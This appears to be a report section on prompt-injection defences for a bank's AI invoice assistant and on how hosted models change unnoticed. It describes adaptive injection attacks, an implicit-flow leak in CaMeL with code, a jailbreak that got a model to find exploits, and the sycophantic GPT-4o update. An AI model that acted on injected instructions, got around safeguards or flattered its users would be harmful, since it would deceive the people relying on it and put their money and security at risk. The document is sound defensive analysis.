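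FIDES's perfect security record depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so FIDES had accurate labels for every attack in the test. A bank labelling its own data could not count on that accuracy. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are right.

Shi and colleagues made their test of Progent demanding in one respect by automatically approving every proposed rule change, to represent a careless user. With no rule changes, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the rules, none succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who never allowed unrestricted payments and always rejected an attacker's account. That assumption is generous, since most paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Shi and colleagues also left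 out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop an attacker from influencing a choice among permitted options.

Progent also adds protection to models that already resist injections well. With Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

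### An independent test of Progent

All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Such tests can be misleading, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking twelve defences with adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including injected instructions for the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly.

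Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They wrote an injection that presented the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the rules. They tested eight ordinary tasks in each of three settings and ran the experiment three times.

| Setting | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
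|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one, probably because of its milder wording. Presenting the action as routine may have made the rule-writing model less likely to treat it as suspicious, but it also made the agent less likely to carry it out. A low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the small model didn't follow the injected instructions there even without it.

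The test did not try the most important attack, in which someone who knows Progent's rules looks for harm the agent can do with calls the rules already allow, such as paying a permitted amount to the wrong account. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. They say the result is consistent with a fixed check being harder to beat than a detector, but they don't claim to have established this.

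The drawbacks were clearer. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent's completion rate on Slack and workspace tasks fell by about half. The small model may have written poor rules, so the drop might be smaller with a stronger one. Shi and colleagues saw little drop with GPT-4o.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything works for "pay the Acme invoice" but not for "deal with Acme's email". In the second request, the choice of action depends on the email's contents, and software cannot determine from the request alone whether the clerk would want a payment, a reply or a phone call. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences.

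Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, but almost 44% of its banking tasks, as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the agent had read the file, FIDES blocked most banking actions, as its designers intended.

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of five types of task in which the agent must rely on information it finds. They tested eight defences, and none combined strong security with high usefulness and low delay. Some defences that controlled the agent's actions used up to three times the computing resources of an undefended agent, while others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

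A system can ask the user to approve any action that depends on untrusted data, as CaMeL does. This keeps the task possible but brings back the problem of approval fatigue. FIDES's yes-or-no answers reduce the number of approvals if the designer can foresee which questions will be useful. The bank could let Acme's email select one action from a short list, such as "pay", "hold" or "ask the clerk", while the bank controls the account and amount. This suits a general office assistant less well because it has far more possible actions.

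None of the three systems protects the clerk from a false report that Acme has changed banks.

### Leaks that labels miss

Information can also leak through what a program does, without appearing in any message. Suppose an agent sends a routine email only when a customer's balance exceeds £1 million. The email contains no private data, but anyone who knows the rule and sees the email learns that the balance is above £1 million. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. FIDES doesn't check for implicit flows, because preventing them would block almost any outward action after the agent had read a secret.

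CaMeL tries to catch them by treating everything inside a secret-dependent condition as secret. Its developers nevertheless demonstrated two side channels, indirect routes by which information escapes, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Garby and colleagues describe two further problems in its tracking. The first is a version of a textbook example:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000000: tmp = False
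if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the balance is above £1 million, the third line sets `tmp` to false and CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret. The fourth line does nothing, so `rich` remains true and unmarked. The last line sends the email, since sending it appears to depend only on public data. With a lower balance, the fourth line sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. The attacker learns which case applies because CaMeL adds the secret label only when an assignment runs.

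The second problem is in the ordinary code outside the interpreter that reruns the program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. One bit may matter little, but nothing tracks the repeated attempts. An attacker who could control the retries could learn a balance of up to about £1 million, to the nearest pound, in 20 attempts.

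Both leaks occur only in programs with a particular structure. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the program from the user's request, so an attacker who controls only an email would struggle to get such a program to run. The leaks are therefore a weaker threat to the invoice assistant than the false account number. They matter more in systems where users might be hostile or might paste an attacker's text into a request.

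Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, as a sounder foundation. Every operation passes labels on, and a program can raise the trust in a value only through an explicit endorsement that a reviewer can find. They prove noninterference, which roughly means that changing a secret input can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The same result protects trusted values from changes to untrusted inputs. A computer has checked the proofs, which cover the actual software that calls the model.

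On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, despite its stronger guarantee. But the proof assumes that the data starts with the correct labels.

### Where the labels come from

All systems that track trust depend on someone labelling data correctly when it enters. FIDES and CaMeL normally trust the user's request, so if the clerk pastes a fraudulent email into it, they trust the email too. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a developer connects a new source of supplier messages and forgets to label it, the system will treat every message as if it had the bank's authority. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, and the developer would soon notice the missing label because legitimate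 tasks would fail.

Even careful labeling can mark data as trusted when an attacker could have influenced it. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent changed the password after seeing a large amount, without reading the untrusted description beside it. The software allowed the change because it treated the amount as trusted. But someone else may have chosen the amount, even if it is accurate, and in a similar system an attacker might choose one that triggers an action.

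Labels also become less precise when text passes through a model. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the context produced a given sentence, so FIDES gives the model's answer the most restrictive label of anything it read. This is safe, but it can block legitimate work. Costa and colleagues mention that a document's label could be raised after a detector has found no injection in it, but they warn that relying on detectors this way could weaken the guarantees.

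*APEX* checks where values came from without tracking labels through the model's reasoning. Its contract lists where each value may come from, and software plants markers in outside text. For example, the software could replace the account number in Acme's email with a random code before the model reads it. If the code then appeared in the account field of a payment, it would show that the model had taken the number from the email, and the software would stop the payment. This works only where the task doesn't need the original value, since the model never sees it.

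### Who writes the rules

A monitor that works correctly will still enforce a bad rule. Copty and colleagues observe that the guarantees of systems such as CaMeL and FIDES depend on policies that somebody has already specified, and ask where those policies come from. The bank's payments team could write a few rules by hand for the invoice assistant and test them, but the bank would probably need a model to write most of the rules for an assistant that handles any request from any employee.

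*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when writing Progent's rules by hand, and that an injection in a tool result might lead a model to loosen the rules. Progent's solver partly addresses the injection risk by detecting every loosening and requiring approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully. The solver can't judge whether the initial rules matched what the user wanted, and an ambiguous request may produce rules that are too broad from the start.

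Using a model to write the rules also makes the defence depend on the model provider again. Shi and colleagues tried several models as the rule writer while keeping the agent the same, and the attack success rate ranged from 1% to just under 5%. A provider's update to the model that writes the bank's rules could therefore change how many attacks succeed, even if the bank had not changed its monitor.

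## In what ways does a hosted model change after a customer has approved it?

When a bank approves an invoice assistant, it has tested a service that its software calls by name. The service's answers depend partly on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and partly on the software that runs the model and turns its calculations into text. The provider may also add hidden instructions to the context, filter requests, or route some of them to a different model. It can change any of these without changing the service's name, and it can stop offering the service.

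| Change | What the customer can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New weights behind the same name | Different answers, and an announcement if the provider makes one | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| New hidden instructions | Different answers | GPT-4o, the same week |
| New safety filter | More refusals or diverted requests | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| Routing to another model | A different quality or style in some answers | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
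| Serving fault | Occasional bad answers that look like ordinary mistakes | Claude, August and September 2025 |
| Retirement of a version | A closing date, after which requests fail | OpenAI's dated versions of GPT-4 |
| Suspension | Requests fail, perhaps without warning | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Loss of access | Notice under the contract | Cursor, August 2026 |

A bank would notice a suspension within minutes, but it might not notice a serving fault for weeks.

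### What a pinned version fixes

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version without the customer doing anything. If the bank's software uses an alias, a new model starts reading supplier emails on whatever day the provider chooses. A pinned version is a fixed, dated release that the customer can request by name. The old weights then stay in use until the bank changes the name in its software, so the bank can test the new release first.

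Even when a customer pins a model version, the provider can still change the filters, the routing and the serving software. Pinning also works only for as long as the provider keeps the old version running. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that OpenAI kept its pinned versions, which it calls snapshots, for only a few months, which forced developers to update regularly. The bank must therefore accept new weights eventually, but pinning lets it choose a date before the old version is shut down.

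### How GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023

The differences between two snapshots can be large. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares how the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, with the default system prompt and low randomness. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | March | June |
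|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts the "happy numbers" in a range (a property based on a number's digits) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answers US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Answers questions that combine several facts, working as an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that runs once software removes any extra text | 52% | 70% |
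| Answers sensitive questions that it should refuse | 21% | 5% |
| Answers the same questions when the user adds a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction. Its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and it answered 8% of the sensitive questions in June, up from 2% in March.

The two rows on code show how an improved model can break a customer's software. The June version of GPT-4 solved more of the 50 programming problems, but it put formatting marks around its code even though the prompt asked for code alone. The website that tested the code couldn't run it with those marks. The bank could have the same problem if its software expected a bare invoice number and a new model started adding a label or quotation marks.

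Chen and colleagues tested a single well-known jailbreak, which told the model to play an amoral chatbot. Over three months, its success rate fell by 47 percentage points on GPT-4 but only from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5. The jailbreak was in the user's own message, so the bank can't use these figures to predict how either model would handle a forged email. They show that a model's resistance to a known attack can change substantially without any action by the customer.

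### Lost ability or changed habit

The prime-number result attracted the most attention, partly because the first version of the paper showed a larger drop. That version tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that "yes" was the right answer to all 500 questions, so a model that always said yes would do as well as one that could test for primes. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

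A model's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gains most of its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which the provider doesn't repeat. The provider then regularly adjusts the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and can suppress abilities as well as bring them out. If this account is right, a customer should expect behaviour to change often and capabilities to stay much the same.

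The 84.0% and 51.1% in the table come from the revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper, which added 500 composite numbers to the test. Their breakdown of the answers implies that the March version got 97.6% of the primes and about 70% of the composites right. The June version got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right, so its overall score was only slightly above the 50% that a program would get by always answering "composite".

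The March version's 70% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who saw it fail on nearly all composites. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could recognise those. Narayanan and Kapoor removed these easy cases by leaving out every number with a factor below 30. The March version apparently had a little real skill, though much less than a score of 97.6% suggested.

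The revised paper gives a likely reason for the drop. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, enough only for an answer. Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version (51.0% and 51.1%). Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change when they repeated the test. This fits their view that the model's behavior had changed, since a model that doesn't write out the steps may still be able to do so. Neither test shows whether a different prompt would have made the June version write them out.

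Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a customer whose system has stopped working suffers equally whether the model has lost a capability or only its behavior has changed. But if only the behavior has changed, the bank may be able to fix the assistant by rewriting the system prompt and testing it again, whereas a lost capability means the bank needs another model.

Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and suspected that users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more concerned that OpenAI changed its models every few months without documenting the changes, which made it hard to build dependable software on them.

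### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed its tests.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signal came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

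The update then went through four kinds of check:

- Standard tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's general behaviour, mostly gave good results.
- Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

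None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured flattery, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk. Testers were uneasy about the update, but users in a trial approved of it, and OpenAI released it. The trial was likely to favour a flattering model because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the flattery.

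OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the hidden system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. A person who used GPT-4o throughout that week could have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again, all under one name.

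OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Outsiders had even less information about the model's hidden instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt, which he compared with the one in use after the rollback. This kind of evidence is weak because models can misstate their own instructions.

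OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. The update affected ChatGPT, so it would have mattered more to a bank whose clerks used ChatGPT directly than to one whose software called a pinned version. But the bank's own approval tests might well have missed the problem too, because testing whether the assistant matches invoices to the ledger wouldn't reveal that the model had become more likely to agree with whoever was writing to it.

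### Three faults in Anthropic's serving software

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody meant to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poor answers from Claude to three faults in the systems that run it.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers and got worse answers | Released on 4 September, complete by 18 September |
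| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25–26 August | The model sometimes couldn't choose the likeliest next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. If its requests were typical, a bank that sent 1,000 supplier emails a day to Anthropic's own service would have had about eight misrouted a day at the first rate and 160 at the worst.

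Misrouting affected some customers far more than others. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The rate for Sonnet 4 also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

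Anthropic exposed the compiler error while fixing a different fault. Claude chooses each token by calculating a probability for every candidate and then picking at random from the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, because two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, without realising that it had also been hiding a second fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens occasionally gave completely wrong results.

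The second fault was hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared with changes in unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. If such a fault occurred while the invoice assistant was copying an account number, the assistant might write a wrong digit, and repeating the test might not reveal the error.

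Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks into the routing error, and released the fix 30 days after the error started. On 12 September, Anthropic told customers in the incident report *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place.

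Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic took weeks to find the problem even with access to its own systems, and a customer would have had to infer it from the answers alone.

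Pinning the model version would not have protected anyone, because the faults lay outside the weights. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but customers cannot verify this directly. In its account, Anthropic discusses the general quality of answers but gives no figures for resistance to prompt injection. A model making more mistakes than usual may also be worse at ignoring hidden instructions, but nobody measured this at the time.

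### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, and the more capable Mythos 5. Three days later it suspended both worldwide. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

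The government responded with export controls that required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American customers whom the order didn't cover. Anthropic argued that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, a customer that had judged Fable 5's risks by comparing it with other models would have had little reason to expect a suspension.

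Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension of nearly three weeks. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than those who used Anthropic's own services. The suspension probably disrupted few established systems, since hardly any bank could have tested and approved a new model in three days. It would have been much more serious a year into the model's use. Pinning a version would not have protected customers either, because the order applied to the whole model.

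The Fable 5 service had also changed when it returned. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic did not change the core model but added a classifier to detect the reported jailbreak. When the classifier flags a request, Anthropic's software blocks it and redirects it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic claims this stops the jailbreak in more than 99% of its tests.

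An invoice for office chairs is unlikely to trigger the classifier, but an invoice from a security firm that lists the vulnerabilities it found might. The bank would then get an answer from a model that it hadn't approved for this job. If the classifier also reads text from emails, a fraudster might be able to add wording that triggers it, so that Opus 4.8 would read the rest of his message. That would help him if Opus 4.8 resists injections less well than Fable 5. This attack is hypothetical, but it shows why a change in routing can matter as much to the bank as a change in weights.

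Anthropic was also in dispute with the US Department of Defense, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the export restrictions came after that label, but this doesn't show that the label caused them. Anthropic attributed the restrictions to the Amazon researchers' findings, according to NDTV Profit.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

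A customer can also lose access to a model because of a dispute between other companies. Cursor is a coding tool that lets users choose among models from several providers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day.

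OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. Existing models would keep working until the closing date, but Cursor would get no new ones, so its users would start to fall behind before losing access to the old ones.

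Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor at their own expense, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists several features that would not have worked this way, including autocomplete and background agents. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at only about 5%. The average user may have had little to lose, but a company that had built its workflows around an OpenAI model would have had to choose and test a replacement.

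The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had been especially concerned about in August. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens the protections around how others use its models and their output, but it has not explained how.

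Users who switched to another model during the autumn had prepared for a deadline that OpenAI then dropped. Those who waited kept their access, but for the last three weeks they relied on an extension with no announced end date.

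## How can a customer tell that a model has changed and whether its defences still hold?

A customer of a hosted model sees only what it sends and what comes back. The bank has to use this to work out whether the service has changed, and whether the invoice assistant still pays the right suppliers and resists forged emails. Some tests detect almost any change for a few cents but don't show how much the change matters. Tests of the bank's actual work are slower and need far more prompts than most people expect.

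### What the provider's labels reveal

The easiest evidence to collect is the information the provider returns with each answer. One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a field called `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to identify the configuration that handled the request. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names 11,600 times each between March and May 2026. The four pinned versions each returned between 37 and 163 different values, and no single value accounted for more than 19% of a version's answers. A bank that retested its assistant whenever the value changed would be testing constantly. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

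Two servers with different configurations may behave alike, so a new value doesn't prove that the answers changed. But it does complicate approvals. The bank's March test report may still be true of the configuration it tested, but nobody can tell from the model's name whether June's emails reach that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim like the report's "unbound". To find out whether the answers changed, the bank has to examine the answers themselves.

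### Fixed prompts and regression tests

The bank could save 200 old supplier emails and run them through the assistant every night. Comparing the answers word for word with the previous night's would raise constant false alarms, because models normally choose tokens partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in hardware and in how servers group requests can still change an answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched off the randomness and sent 100 prompts to several hosting services and to their own copies of the same open-weight models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

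A regression test instead checks whether an answer still has the properties the task requires. For the invoice assistant, ordinary software could check that the model returns only the invoice number, picks the right row in the ledger and asks the clerk when two invoices match. The bank needs a separate set of tests for each task, because an update can make a model better at one task and worse at another, as GPT-4's did in 2023.

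These tests can miss real changes. Cai and colleagues compared several models with quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save money. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. The bank may reasonably ignore a difference that small if it sees no decline on its own tasks, but the greater risk is a decline in something nobody thought to test.

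### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the assistant matches 95% of emails to the right invoice, and the bank wants to notice if a new version manages only 92%. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.92, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 prompts per version. With only 200 prompts per version, the bank would detect the fall less than a quarter of the time.

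The formula assumes independent samples, with different emails for each version. The bank can usually manage with fewer if it gives both versions the same emails, because an email that confuses one version will often confuse the other. Only the emails on which exactly one version is right then count as evidence of a difference. If d is their share of the total, the number of emails needed is roughly

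n = 7.84 × (d − 0.03²) ÷ 0.03².

If 4% of the emails go from right to wrong under the new version and 1% go from wrong to right, d is 0.05 and the bank needs about 430 emails. Random variation in the output reduces this advantage because the versions also disagree by chance. With d at 0.10, the bank needs about 860 emails. At 0.122, the level expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, it again needs 1,055. The bank can remove some of this noise by running each email several times and comparing average scores.

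A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every night on a model that never changes, would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the bank repeated the test on fresh emails before acting on an alarm, about one a year would remain.

Tests of injection resistance often end with no successful attacks. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A test with no successes in 300 trials therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A fraudster who can send hundreds of emails may still succeed at a 1% rate.

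The 300 trials also have to be independent. Suppose the bank wrote 30 forged emails and ran each one ten times. If each email either always works or never does, the bank has only 30 independent trials, and a clean result is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 9.5%. If the model's output is random, repeats add some information because an email that fails once may succeed later, but a new kind of attack usually adds more. The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

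### Comparing the distributions of answers

A customer can test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, rather than marking answers right or wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares a service's answers with reference answers. The customer can generate the reference answers from the published weights if the model is open-weight, or use answers it saved when it approved the service if the model is closed.

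The test defines the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the share of positions at which they have the same token. Its statistic, the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers.

Suppose two old answers agree at 40% of positions on average, as do two new ones, but an old answer and a new one agree at only 30%. The statistic is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If the model hadn't changed, the statistic would be close to zero. To judge whether 0.2 could be due to chance, software can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a statistic of at least 0.2.

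Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. The test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. A bank might therefore notice that a provider had retrained a model without knowing what the training was for. The test was much worse at distinguishing full-precision weights from the same weights at half precision.

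In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models from nine companies, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's copies failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Every copy from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together. The test can't show what a company had done to its copy, and a large maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is only a moderate guide to quality. In the coding tests, MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how far two services' accuracy differed.

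Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its quantised copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected a quantised copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy supplied every answer, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues reported. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to unofficial resellers, cautions that passing it doesn't certify that a reseller is supplying the advertised model.

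### Tracking token probabilities

A single token can carry more information if the service also returns its probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest candidates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" ten times, request one token each time and average the value for each candidate. Their statistic is

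S = average, over all candidate tokens, of |new mean − old mean|.

Random splits again show how large S could be by chance. On small open-weight models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Sending one request an hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test at the same sampling rate.

The researchers monitored 189 services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They couldn't confirm what had happened. Of the companies they asked, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

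They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the same reasoning as for the 300 injection trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 changes per service each year, half the average of 0.86 across all companies. One of the 19 was a pinned version of GPT-4o that returned 129 different fingerprint values in Ristea and Mavroudis's later survey. The two periods don't overlap, but the results suggest that OpenAI's fingerprint can vary widely without a noticeable change in the answers.

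Many customers can't use this method. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that didn't offer them in March 2025.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieve similar sensitivity using text alone. They turn off random sampling, so the model should always choose its likeliest token. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but for a few prompts two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decide between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie. The method has three steps:

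1. Send many short, random prompts three times each, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the tokens with the record.

Even if a model hasn't changed, a prompt with an exact tie would give the same token three times in a row in a quarter of checks. All five prompts would give repeated tokens like this by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks. The researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. In 23 days, they found changes in 8 of 53 services. Together's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected an old Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. Most of the services were cheap, so the rate may not apply to a provider's flagship models.

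The newest test, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), asks a service to choose from short lists of options such as numbers, letters or colours. The questions have no right answer, but models differ in which options they pick most often, even when they are supposed to choose at random. The test asks five questions 50 times each and uses a chi-squared test to compare each set of answers with 1,000 stored ones. It then combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the strongest evidence, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones.

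The test told the two models apart in most of the 240 pairings of 16 recent models, including pairings of neighbouring Claude models. Each check cost at most about five cents in the cases the researchers priced. The test sometimes also raised an alarm when only the settings had changed. That is useful to a bank that wants to know about any change, but the bank would still have to find the cause. The researchers tested whole-model substitutions, so the results don't show how well the test would detect a small update to one model.

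### What to do after an alarm

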